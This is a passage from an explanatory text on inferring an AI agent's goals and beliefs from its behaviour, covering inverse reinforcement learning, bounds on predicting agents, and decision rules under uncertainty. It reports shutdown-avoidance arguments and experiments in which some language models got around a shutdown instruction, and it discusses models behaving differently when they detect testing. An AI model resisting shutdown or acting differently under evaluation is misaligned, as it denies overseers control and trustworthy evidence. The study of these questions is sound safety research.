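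Larian and colleagues express this in terms of differences between runs. Here, the difference is the number of parcels, broken vases and shutdowns in the option the robot took, minus the corresponding numbers in the option it rejected. This gives (−1, −1, 0) for Monday and (4, 1, 0) for Tuesday. The last entry, for shutdowns, is zero both times. If it is zero for every pair of runs in an environment, no feedback from that environment is informative about σ.

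If σ is above 2, the robot would give up 2 parcels to hide from a supervisor who is coming to switch it off, and if σ is below 2, it would not. The observed behavior doesn't settle which is true. It also doesn't settle whether the robot would give up a whole day's deliveries, or break every vase in the building, to hide.

The robot will still break a vase for 5 parcels and spare one for half a parcel, provided that both options carry the same chance of a shutdown. But suppose that on a new floor the supervisor switches the robot off after one broken vase in a hundred. Breaking a vase for 5 parcels now gains the robot 5 − λ − σ/100, which is negative when λ = 4 and σ is above 100. If the observer has reason to believe that σ is at most 50, the prediction that the robot will break the vase holds again, because the gain is at least half a parcel.

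Some behavior would limit σ from only one side. If the robot passes its own off switch every evening, when a shutdown would cost no parcels, and never presses it, then σ is at least zero. The observer can't tell from this how strongly the robot dislikes a shutdown. To put an upper limit on σ, the observer has to see the robot accept a shutdown that it could have prevented at a known cost.

### Watching the agent in several environments

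Observing the agent in a different environment can reveal more about its reward, because a change to the reward that doesn't affect behavior in one environment may affect it in another. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose own reward stays the same across tasks while a known task reward varies. If the personal reward depends only on the state, two personal rewards lead to the same optimal behavior in every task only if they differ by a constant.

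An observer who can design the tasks can find the reward quickly. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth zero. The observer adds a known bonus for staying in each state. If the person stays, their reward plus the bonus is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. Each task halves the remaining range for every state at once. Starting from rewards between −1 and 1, ten tasks give each one to within about 0.001, however many states there are. The same method works for the robot's λ, by offering 2.5 parcels for a vase, then 1.75 or 3.25, and so on.

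If the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never learn the reward. Amin and colleagues show that it can still limit its mistakes, meaning tasks in which it does worse than the person would have done by more than a tolerated loss ε. If the person demonstrates the right behavior after each mistake, the number of mistakes grows no faster than *d*² log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of unknown numbers in the reward. A learner that always gets the same task learns nothing more about the reward after the first demonstration, but it can repeat the behavior it was shown.

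Cao and colleagues show that the policies of two noisy agents with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if the agents' environments differ enough. As in Rust's model, one policy leaves a free value for each state, so 20 values remain free with 20 states and 4 actions. The policy of a second agent with a different environment or discount factor provides 60 more numbers, three for each state.

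Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that is easy to check. Build a matrix with one row for each state and action and one column for the value of each state in each environment. In each environment's columns, the row holds the coefficients of V(*s*) − γE[V(*s′*)]. For |S| states, the two agents determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it has that many independent rows. For the two-state agent before and after the engineer swaps the buttons, it is:

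| | V(A), original | V(B), original | V(A), swapped | V(B), swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 in A | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Button 2 in A | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Button 1 in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Button 2 in B | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, so watching a noisy agent under both wirings determines its reward up to a constant. This also follows directly, because a change to the reward stays hidden only if it amounts to shaping in both environments. The buttons in B work as before, so both shapings must use the same V. Button 1 in A then requires 0.1 V(A) = V(A) − 0.9 V(B), so V(A) = V(B), and the change only adds a constant.

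Observing an exactly optimal agent reveals less, but it can still rule out some rewards. If the agent still goes to B after the swap, the reward for button 2 in A can be at most 0.1 times the reward for button 1 in A plus 0.9 times the reward for staying in B. That limit is −0.1 under reward 2 and −0.09 under the shaped version of reward 1. Both give button 2 in A a reward of 0, which is above the limit, so the new observation excludes them.

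### Where several environments fall short

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward when the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. A robot could get an extra 5 units of reward on warm days, and its choices wouldn't reveal this in any warehouse. This is harmless while the robot can't affect the temperature. If it gets access to the thermostat, the hidden part of its reward matters, just as σ does when the robot can influence a shutdown.

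Most predictions don't require recovering the reward fully. In a test on a grid with wind, where the wind direction is part of the state, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the true reward. But after they observed four agents that faced different distributions of wind, observing more agents revealed nothing new, and the reward they inferred gave the right policy for a new distribution. Their general rule is that every reward that fits the observed agents gives the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing another agent there would not narrow the set of rewards that fit.

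Their rank condition assumes that the observer knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where small errors can lead to the wrong reward. An agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in state 1. In the first environment it lands in state 0 three quarters of the time, whatever it does. In the second it lands there a quarter of the time, except that one action in one state changes the probability slightly. The rank condition holds however small this change is. But the agent's actions barely matter in either environment, so it acts almost at random, and so would an agent with the opposite reward. An observer with limited data could easily infer the opposite reward, and an agent optimizing that reward would do poorly in a third environment where it can choose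 its state.

They therefore measure how different two environments are by the angle θ between the sets of shaping changes that behavior in each environment does not reveal. Their bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. They also show that a reward learned in one environment transfers approximately to others where nearly the same changes go undetected.

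Data from two agents can also mislead an observer who doesn't know their discount factors, because finding only one reward that explains both agents is no evidence that the assumed discount factors are right. In a small test problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), every pair of discount factors the researchers tried gave exactly one such reward, up to a constant, but about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

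Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose from a fixed list of environments. Their method goes through the whole list until it has a usable estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment with the most remaining information about the reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the observer knows how noisy the agent is. The worst loss across the list then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* after *n* rounds, regardless of the list's length. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

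For environments that aren't on the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations are collected, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal. For example, a laboratory that can rearrange the shelves, vases and pallets, but never gives the robot a choice that affects a shutdown, will eventually be able to learn λ to any precision but will still know nothing about σ.

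## Bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment

An observer who knew the warehouse robot's reward exactly could still fail to predict what it would do in a new environment, because its choices also depend on what it expects its actions to cause. Suppose the observer knows that each parcel adds 1 to the reward and each broken vase subtracts 3. A warning lamp beside the narrow aisle flashes on half of all days, and a trip through that aisle breaks a vase on exactly those days. The robot takes the narrow aisle for 10 parcels when the lamp is dark and the wide aisle for 9 when it flashes.

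The robot may expect breakages because the flashing lamp distracts workers, who bump the shelves, or because passing forklifts set off the lamp and also shake the shelves. Both beliefs produce the same behavior. If the staff disconnect the lamp, a robot with the first belief expects no more breakages and takes the narrow aisle every day. A robot with the second belief still expects a breakage every other day, so the narrow aisle is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 to it, and it takes the wide aisle.

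Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that behavior alone can't identify both an agent's goal and its beliefs, because many pairings fit. So far we have mostly taken the beliefs as given and looked for the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, instead assume that an observer knows the agent's utility but not its beliefs about cause and effect, and ask which decisions the observer can rule out after the environment changes.

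### The causal models that fit

A structural causal model consists of variables, a rule that computes each variable from the others and from unobserved background factors, and probabilities for those factors. To work out what an intervention does, we replace the rule for one variable and keep the others unchanged. Disconnecting the lamp, for example, replaces its rule with "always dark".

Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI has a model of this kind and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under it, where utility runs from 0 to 1. They also assume grounding, which means that the model gives the right probabilities for everything observed in the training environment, whichever decision the AI takes there. A grounded AI may still be wrong about why those things happen.

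The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, X and Y. Its utility is 1 if the patient has a good outcome and 0 otherwise. The observer knows how often each treatment succeeds in patients with high and with normal blood pressure. The AI will now work in a setting where something has given every patient high blood pressure.

The table shows two models that Bellot and colleagues construct. Each has five equally common types of patient, and everything that happens in training is the same in both.

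| Blood pressure in training | Good outcome in training | Good outcome if blood pressure is high, model 1 | Good outcome if blood pressure is high, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | X only | X only | X only |
| High | Both | Both | Both |
| Normal | X only | Neither | Y only |
| Normal | Y only | X only | Y only |
| Normal | Neither | X only | Y only |

Under model 1, X would succeed in 80% of patients after the change and Y in 20%. Under model 2, X would succeed in 40% and Y in 80%. An AI with model 1 would choose X and one with model 2 would choose Y, though nothing in the training data distinguishes the two models.

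### The preference gap

The preference gap of X over Y is the expected utility of X minus that of Y after the change, according to the AI's own model. It is 0.6 under model 1 and −0.4 under model 2. If the gap is positive under every model that fits the observed behavior, the AI will not choose Y.

We can find the smallest possible gap by separating the 40% of patients who already have high blood pressure from the rest. Raising everyone's blood pressure changes nothing for this 40%, and X succeeds in all of them and Y in half. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond with high blood pressure, so in the worst case for X, it fails in all of them and Y always succeeds. X then succeeds in 40% of all patients and Y in 80%, so the smallest possible gap is −0.4.

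In general, for a yes/no outcome, the guaranteed gap of X over Y is

P_X(high, good) + P_Y(high, bad) − 1

where P_X(high, good) is the share of patients who have high blood pressure and a good outcome when everyone gets X, and P_Y(high, bad) is the share who have high blood pressure and a bad outcome when everyone gets Y. For the medical AI this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The guaranteed gap of Y over X is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The reasoning is the same as in Manski's worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect, except that the bounds here are on what the AI expects. They are also sharp, because Bellot and colleagues construct a model that reaches each limit.

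The method succeeds in an example where more patients have high blood pressure. Suppose 90% have it in training. With X, 80% of all patients have high blood pressure and a good outcome, and with Y, 70% have high blood pressure and a bad one. After the change, X must succeed in at least 80% of patients and Y in at most 30%. The guaranteed gap is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so every AI that fits the assumptions will reject Y.

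Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. Suppose that with a third treatment, 15% of patients have high blood pressure and a bad outcome. The guaranteed gap of X over this treatment is 0.8 + 0.15 − 1 = −0.05, so the AI might choose it and is only weakly predictable. If that share were 40%, the gap would be at least 0.2 and the AI would certainly choose X.

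The formula also shows when prediction is impossible. Neither of the two shares can exceed the share of patients with high blood pressure. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure and at most half of the patients in training have high blood pressure, the sum can't be above 1. Only 40% of the medical AI's training patients had high blood pressure, so its behavior would have been unpredictable whatever the outcomes.

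The AI may also know something about the patient, such as that they get frequent headaches. High blood pressure can cause headaches, so the change may alter who has them. The guaranteed gap for patients with headaches is

P_X(high, headaches, good) / *m* + P_Y(high, headaches, bad) / *m* − 1

where *m* is the largest share of patients who could have headaches after the change. It equals the share who have both high blood pressure and headaches in training, plus everyone with normal blood pressure. Suppose 90% have high blood pressure and 30% have it along with headaches, so *m* is 0.4. If X succeeds in 27 of those 30 points and Y fails in 24, the guaranteed gap is 0.675 + 0.6 − 1, or about 0.28. Had we simply compared the success rates in those patients, 90% and 20%, we would have reported 0.7.

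Observing the AI in more than one environment can help, as it did with rewards. Suppose the change will raise everyone's blood pressure and also take everyone off aspirin. In ordinary records, 60% of patients have high blood pressure and half of those take no aspirin, so only 30% match the new conditions and neither treatment can be ruled out. In a trial that takes everyone off aspirin, 60% match, and a gap of up to 0.2 can be guaranteed. This requires the AI to be grounded in the trial as well as in the ordinary records. The observer can use whichever environment gives the tighter limit for each treatment, and Bellot and colleagues prove that adding an environment never loosens the bounds.

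### Changes that nobody specifies

Suppose the AI and the observer know that the process behind blood pressure will change, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can then never rule out any decision, whatever the training data. The guaranteed gap is −1 for every pair of decisions.

This is because an unspecified change could give every patient the blood pressure they did not have in training. Nobody has seen how any of them would respond at that blood pressure, so one model that fits the observations has X failing in all of them and Y succeeding in all of them. When we knew that the change would make everyone's blood pressure high, we could reason from the patients who already had high blood pressure, since theirs would not change. With an unspecified change, we cannot count on any patient's blood pressure staying the same.

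Some information about the new environment makes it possible to predict part of what the AI will do. Suppose the AI moves to an older population, where everybody knows that 90% have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training, but nobody knows why. Out of every 100 patients, X could fail in at most the 60 who used to have normal blood pressure, so it succeeds in at least 30 of the 90 who now have high blood pressure, or a third. Y could succeed in up to 80 of the 90. X's success rate minus Y's is therefore at least 3/9 − 8/9 = −5/9, which the paper gives as −0.55. For Y's rate minus X's, the paper's formula gives a lower bound of −1. That formula isn't always sharp, as Bellot and colleagues say, and counting patients directly raises the bound to −0.89. Both bounds are negative, so the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

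The observer is better off here than under the transfer theorem for rewards, because they know the utility and it lies between 0 and 1. A change that affects few cases can therefore shift the gap only slightly.

### Perceived fairness and perceived harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask what the observer can infer about the AI's view of its own decisions. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a person if its utility would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. The fairness gap is the difference between these two utilities according to the AI's model, and an AI that intends to be fair would keep it at zero.

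Suppose X succeeds in 70% of female patients. The AI's model might imply that, had they been men, it would have succeeded in all of them or in none. The gap, their success rate as men minus their actual rate, is therefore between −0.7 and +0.3. These limits are sharp, and the interval between them always has width 1 and includes zero. So outcomes can never show that an AI intends to be unfair or that it is close to fair.

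Another definition compares outcomes when we change only the group and hold everything else fixed. Bellot and colleagues say the data constrain the answer in this case, but the constraint is weak, since a short calculation from the formula shows that these bounds also always include zero and are at least 1 wide.

Perceived harm is a better case. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as harming a patient if the patient would have done better under some baseline decision. Suppose X succeeds in 90% of patients and Y in 60%. Choosing Y over X harms the patients for whom X would have succeeded and Y fails. They make up at least 90 − 60 = 30% of all patients, and at most 40%, because Y fails in only 40%. Choosing X over Y harms between 0 and 10% of patients. An AI grounded in these data must therefore expect choosing Y over X to harm at least 30% of patients, whatever else it believes.

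The paper prints different limits. Its lower limit is the sum of the two success rates minus 1, and its upper limit is the smaller of the two rates. Those are the correct limits for the share of patients in whom both treatments would succeed. If X succeeded in everyone and Y in half, the printed formula would put the harm from choosing X at exactly 50%, although X could not harm anybody. Replacing the success rate of the chosen treatment with its failure rate corrects the formula.

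### Relaxing the assumptions

The table gives the guaranteed gaps that Bellot and colleagues report for the medical AI under different assumptions. All but the last row concern a change that gives everyone high blood pressure.

| Assumption | X over Y | Y over X |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match the training data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs are within 0.1 of the training data | −0.55 | −0.88 |
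| AI's own goal is met in at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing known about the AI's own goal | −1 | −1 |
| Change unspecified, but 90% will have high blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |

The second row allows any probability in the AI's model to be off by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues found the row's numbers by sampling models at random and keeping the worst, which can miss the true worst case. Moving a tenth of the patients directly from the helpful group to the unhelpful one gives −0.6 and −0.9. In the successful example, the same allowance lowers the guaranteed gap from 0.5 to 0.3. The gap falls by twice the allowance, so it reaches zero at an allowance of 0.25, the breakdown point.

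An AI may also fail to notice small differences between decisions. Bellot and colleagues model this by ruling out a decision only if the guaranteed gap exceeds a stated margin. In the successful example, the AI still rejects Y if the margin is below 0.5.

The third row is more important for AI safety. Training may have given the AI a goal that is correlated with the utility the observer measures but differs from it. For example, the medical AI might pursue its own idea of a patient's health instead of the biomarker its developers track. Suppose that whenever the biomarker is good, the AI's own goal is met at least 90% of the time. The guaranteed gap of X over Y is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64.

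This assumption can never rule out a decision by itself, because the guaranteed gap is a share of patients minus 1, which can't be above zero even if the 90% becomes 100%. The AI's goal could be met just as often when the biomarker is bad. If we also assume that its goal fails in at least 90% of the cases where the biomarker is bad, the successful example gives 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.7) − 1 = 0.35, and the AI rejects Y. Any agreement above two thirds would be enough. The observer needs to know about this agreement only in training, because the bound already assumes the worst case for all other patients, which covers what happens after the change.

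If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured utility, every gap from −1 to 1 is possible, so the observer can't make any predictions.

Knowledge of the causal structure, by contrast, can tighten the bounds. Suppose 40% of patients have high blood pressure, 30% have both high blood pressure and kidney disease, and nothing unobserved affects both blood pressure and the outcome once we know whether a patient has kidney disease. Among patients with high blood pressure, X succeeds in 90% of those with kidney disease and 60% of the others, while Y succeeds in 30% and 20%. Without the assumption about structure, the lower bound on X's success rate minus Y's if everyone had high blood pressure is −0.38. With the assumption, the only unknown is the share of patients who would then have kidney disease, which is between 30% and 90%. X would succeed in at least 69% of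 patients and Y in at most 29%, so the difference is at least 0.4.

That is a large gain from one assumption, but the bounds are about the AI's beliefs, so the AI has to accept the assumption too. A developer who knows from medical research that blood pressure works this way can't use that knowledge to bound the behavior of an AI that believes otherwise.

### How well the assumptions fit present AI systems

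The strongest assumption is that the observer knows the utility. Developers know the reward they used in training, but Levine warns that an agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially where deployment differs from training. The relaxed version requires a number for how closely the AI's goal follows the measured one, and nobody can determine that number from the outcomes.

Grounding is easier to accept, at least for a system with long experience of one environment. A language model has also learned about many other environments from text. If what it learned is true, the observer's bounds are still valid, though wider than necessary, because the extra knowledge can only remove models from the set. False beliefs could make the bounds invalid. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent isn't competent in the real environment, we can construct a different environment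 in which the same policy looks competent. An observer who assumes competence without checking it may therefore infer beliefs that make the behavior look competent but that the agent doesn't hold.

Some theory supports the idea that capable agents act on a causal model. Bellot and colleagues rely partly on a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine explains with another pair of treatments. Suppose one treatment cures 30% of patients, and the other works only in patients with a certain hidden trait. An experimenter varies how common the trait is and tells the agent. If the agent switches to the second treatment once half of the patients have the trait, it must expect that treatment to cure 60% of those who have it, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Repeating this for enough interventions recovers the whole causal model behind the utility, exactly if the agent is optimal and approximately if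 it is nearly optimal.

So an observer who can try every intervention can identify one model, while an observer who has seen a single environment can get only Bellot and colleagues' bounds. Most developers are somewhere in between. Levine says it is an open problem how many experiments are needed when each one shows only a single choice, and suggests starting with two-variable cases, where we can compute the identified set exactly.

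*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the result to agents with multi-step goals. It covers only fully observed environments, and it shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The bounds also assume that each decision has its effect once, without feedback, which poorly describes an AI agent that spends a day on a software project and responds to the results of its own earlier steps.

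It is also unclear whether current systems have a single set of beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests this directly by inferring a single belief from a model's answers to questions about probabilities, using it to predict the model's decisions, and then trying the reverse. If a model's stated probabilities and its decisions came from different beliefs, bounds that assume one causal model could be wrong about both.

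Suppose the AI can tell whether it is being tested, and every recorded case is a test. Because the new environment sets "being tested" to "no", a value that no recorded case has, both shares in the formula are zero and the guaranteed gap is −1. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that when behavior depends on signs of being evaluated, a finite set of tests may fit several hypotheses about the system's alignment.

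Bellot and colleagues leave out asking the AI what it would do, because its answer may not match its later choice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest AI, even with perfect feedback. Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions about weather reports, and can check its answers about rainfall but not about sunshine, which they don't observe. An honest AI reports what it believes about the sunshine, while another AI gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both can answer every training question correctly, so their behavior in training doesn't show which one is honest.

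All the bounds assume unlimited data, and Bellot and colleagues advise caution with small samples. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, train a single model that takes a dataset and returns a probability distribution over a causal effect, designed to cover the values in the identified set and no others. Such a model could replace the separate formulas for different kinds of change and also account for sample size. But it estimates causal effects in the world, and applying its answers to an AI's beliefs would still require grounding.

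## Counting, weighting or hedging over the remaining goals

Even carefully computed bounds leave some questions open. Every λ from 1 to 4 implies that the warehouse robot will break a vase for 5 parcels, but whether it will break one for 2 parcels depends on where λ falls in that range. To get an answer anyway, an observer can count the goals that imply each answer, assign probabilities to the goals, look for an action that does tolerably well under all of them, or choose one goal to represent the rest. Each method relies on something beyond the robot's behavior.

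### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether a trained agent will let itself be switched off in a new situation. They start from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. This is the feasible reward set restricted to rewards that depend only on the state.

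In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with its training. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the shutdown setting, the agent arrives in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and it collects the shutdown state's reward once. The other actions lead to more unvisited states. Some of these are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them and collect their reward each time.

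Suppose the agent can either shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward. The table shows a goal that favors shutdown and a second goal that swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and room 1.

| | Original goal | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown (paid once) | 5 | 0.1 |
| Room 1 (paid every step) | 0.1 | 5 |
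| Room 2 (paid every step) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Room 3 (paid every step) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value of the best room | 3 | 50 |
| Best choice | Shut down | Stay in room 1 |

The agent saw none of these four states in training, so both goals fit its training behavior equally well.

The general proof works the same way. Let *N* be the expected discounted number of visits to a recurrent state if the agent goes there and keeps returning. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must be at least *N* times the reward of the recurrent state, so when *N* is above 1, the shutdown state has the higher reward. After the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the higher one *N* times by staying on or the lower one once by shutting down, so it stays on.

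*N* exceeds 1 if the discount factor is high enough. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and ten more for each return, *N* is about 0.6 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 9.6 with 0.99.

With *n* such recurrent states, every goal that favors shutdown has *n* swapped versions that don't. No two shutdown goals share a swapped version, because we can identify the swap from the recurrent state with the highest reward and undo it to recover the original goal. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is three quarters for three rooms and 99% for 99 rooms.

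Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions themselves:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Every goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely to be the one it learns.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state that it visited in training.

The proof also requires that the agent was never shut down in training, since otherwise the swap could change a reward that training had constrained. For the same reason, the agent must not have been able to reach the new states from the training states, because a large enough reward in room 1 would then have drawn it there.

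The rule against negative rewards affects the result. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the agent's best behavior unchanged only in a task that never ends, and here it makes staying on more or less attractive. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −5 and each room a reward of −1. Staying on gives a total of −10, so the agent shuts down, and it still shuts down after any of the swaps. If we draw the four rewards uniformly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown is best once in 4,000 draws, compared with about one in eight when we draw them between −1 and 1.

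### Whether equal counting describes trained systems

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues against the assumption of equal likelihood. He imagines that you come across somebody's unattended pet albino snake, and you will probably walk away. You could also steal the snake, kill it or scare children with it, but listing these options hardly lowers the chance that you walk away, because you learned from other situations how to behave in this one. Under equal likelihood, an AI that had never encountered an albino snake would be as likely to learn a goal that favors stealing it as one that favors leaving it alone, and each extra option would lower the chance that it walks away.

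Thorstad argues that present systems instead learn to represent features such as theft and danger, and respond to those features in new situations. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honor shutdown requests may honor them in places it has never been.

This seems right as a criticism of the number *n*/(*n* + 1). The proof needs only that each goal is as likely as its swapped versions, but a system that generalizes through features breaks that condition too. If a goal that favors shutdown is *k* times as likely as each of its *n* swapped versions, the same argument guarantees only that the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least *n*/(*n* + *k*). With 99 recurrent states and *k* = 1,000, this lower bound falls from 99% to 9%.

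However, the objection doesn't determine *k*. The CoinRun agent also generalized through a feature, but it was the wrong one. A preference for natural features removes most of the odd goals from the count but can leave both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". Thorstad accepts the related point that standard training may include too little experience of shutdown requests.

The experiments Thorstad reviews don't settle *k* either. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained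 that they could shut down by continuing to ask for problems. Behavior that changes this much with the wording looks like neither a random draw from a set of goals nor a settled habit of honoring requests.

The count still supports the weaker claim that training can leave shutdown-avoiding goals in the set, so "the agent will accept shutdown" is not a robust conclusion in this setting. One such goal would be enough to show this, without any probabilities.

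### Probabilities that data never revise

Instead of counting, an observer can put a prior (a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data) over the goals and update it with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of one goal against another by how much better it predicted the data. Values of λ below 1 predicted the wrong aisle on Monday and values above 4 predicted the wrong one on Tuesday, so their probability falls to zero. But λ = 2 and λ = 3 made the same predictions on both days. If λ = 2 was twice as likely as λ = 3 before Monday, it is still twice as likely on Wednesday, and repeating the same observations would not change that ratio.

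Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, use the term "unrevisable" for the part of a prior that spreads probability among values that predict the same data. Evidence can revise the remaining part, which sets how likely each possible pattern of data is.

Suppose the robot can now deliver 10 parcels and break a vase, or deliver 8 and break nothing. It breaks the vase if λ is below 2. Under a flat prior on λ from 1 to 4, the chance of a breakage is 1/3, because the stretch from 1 to 2 is a third of the range.

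Another observer might put the flat prior on the vase's share of the total weight, λ/(1 + λ). This share is 1/2 when λ = 1, 2/3 when λ = 2 and 4/5 when λ = 4. The chance of a breakage is then

(2/3 − 1/2) / (4/5 − 1/2) = (1/6) / (3/10) = 5/9

Other choices give other answers:

| Quantity with a flat prior | Chance that the robot breaks the vase |
|---|---|
| λ, in parcels per vase | 1/3 |
| Logarithm of λ | 1/2 |
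| Vase's share of the total weight | 5/9 |
| 1/λ, in vases per parcel | 2/3 |

Each of these priors sounds neutral and fits the robot's behavior perfectly, and more of the same behavior would never make them agree. The Alignment Auditor's distribution over reward weights has the same weakness wherever the text it learned from doesn't constrain a weight.

A single prior also makes the range look narrower than it is. With the flat prior on the vase's share, the shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability runs from λ = 1 to about 3.35. It leaves out the values from there to 4, which also fit everything the robot did. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, proved that with large samples, Bayesian intervals of this kind leave out part of the estimated identified set, while ordinary confidence intervals extend beyond it. They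 advise researchers to report the estimated set, and information about the prior within it, alongside the Bayesian interval.

Giacomini and Kitagawa keep one prior for the part that data can revise and combine it with every possible way of spreading probability among observationally equivalent values. This gives a lowest and a highest probability for each claim. With unlimited data on Mondays and Tuesdays, the probability that the robot breaks a vase for 2 parcels ranges from 0 to 1. For 5 parcels it is exactly 1, which matches the robust conclusion.

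The method is more informative when the data are limited. Suppose a few runs through the narrow aisle put its average at 10 parcels, with a standard error of 0.2. The upper limit on λ is the true average minus 6. The robot would certainly break a vase to gain 4.2 parcels if the true average is below 10.2, which has a probability of 84%. So the probability of a breakage is at least 84%, whatever we believe about where λ lies within its range.

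In a 2020 draft of the paper, Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy. Economists often assume only the signs of some effects and use a supposedly uninformative prior for the rest. Giacomini and Kitagawa learned little from the sign assumptions alone, so the usual conclusions came mostly from the prior. Every 90% interval that held for all priors included zero.

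They don't argue that everybody should use many priors. If somebody has a good reason for one particular prior in the set, the ordinary calculation is valid. For example, evidence about the penalties that robot makers usually choose would be a good reason to favor some values of λ. The trouble comes from priors that people choose because they look neutral.

### Acting well under every goal

Acting on the robot's behalf is a different problem from predicting what it will do. Suppose the owner buys a second machine that has to serve the same unknown λ. It can either earn 10 parcels and break a vase, or earn 7 and break nothing. The owner needs a choice that turns out reasonably well whichever λ is correct.

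The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. Breaking the vase is worth 10 − λ, which is 9 if λ = 1 and 6 if λ = 4. Sparing it is worth 7 whatever λ is. The worst case is 6 for breaking the vase and 7 for sparing it, so maximin picks sparing it.

Another rule, minimax regret, is based on how much each option loses compared with the best option for the same λ. Breaking the vase loses λ − 3 when λ is above 3, and sparing it loses 3 − λ when λ is below 3.

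| | Value if λ = 1 | Value if λ = 4 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 9 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Spare the vase | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Minimax regret breaks the vase. The two rules agree about λ and about every payoff, and they still recommend opposite actions.

In simple choices like this one, maximin is equivalent to setting λ to 4, and minimax regret is equivalent to setting it to 2.5, the midpoint. Under both rules, the agent would spare the vase if the safe option were worth 8 parcels and break it if that option were worth 5.

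Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to an agent that plans many steps ahead with an uncertain reward. They find maximin too conservative, because it prepares for the worst reward even when every policy does badly under that reward. Minimax regret instead picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much better the best policy would have done under the same reward. If the chosen policy's largest regret is 1, no other policy can beat it by more than 1, whichever candidate reward is correct.

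Choosing at random can reduce the regret further. If the second machine breaks the vase with probability *q*, its regret is *q* if λ = 4 and 2(1 − *q*) if λ = 1. The larger of the two is smallest at *q* = 2/3, where both are 2/3 of a parcel. Under maximin, the machine still never breaks the vase. For decisions under partial identification, Molinari refers readers to textbooks that Manski published in 2005 and 2007. Manski has used minimax regret to choose between medical treatments when their effects are only partly known. This often means giving each treatment to a fraction of the patients, much as the machine breaks the vase on only some days.

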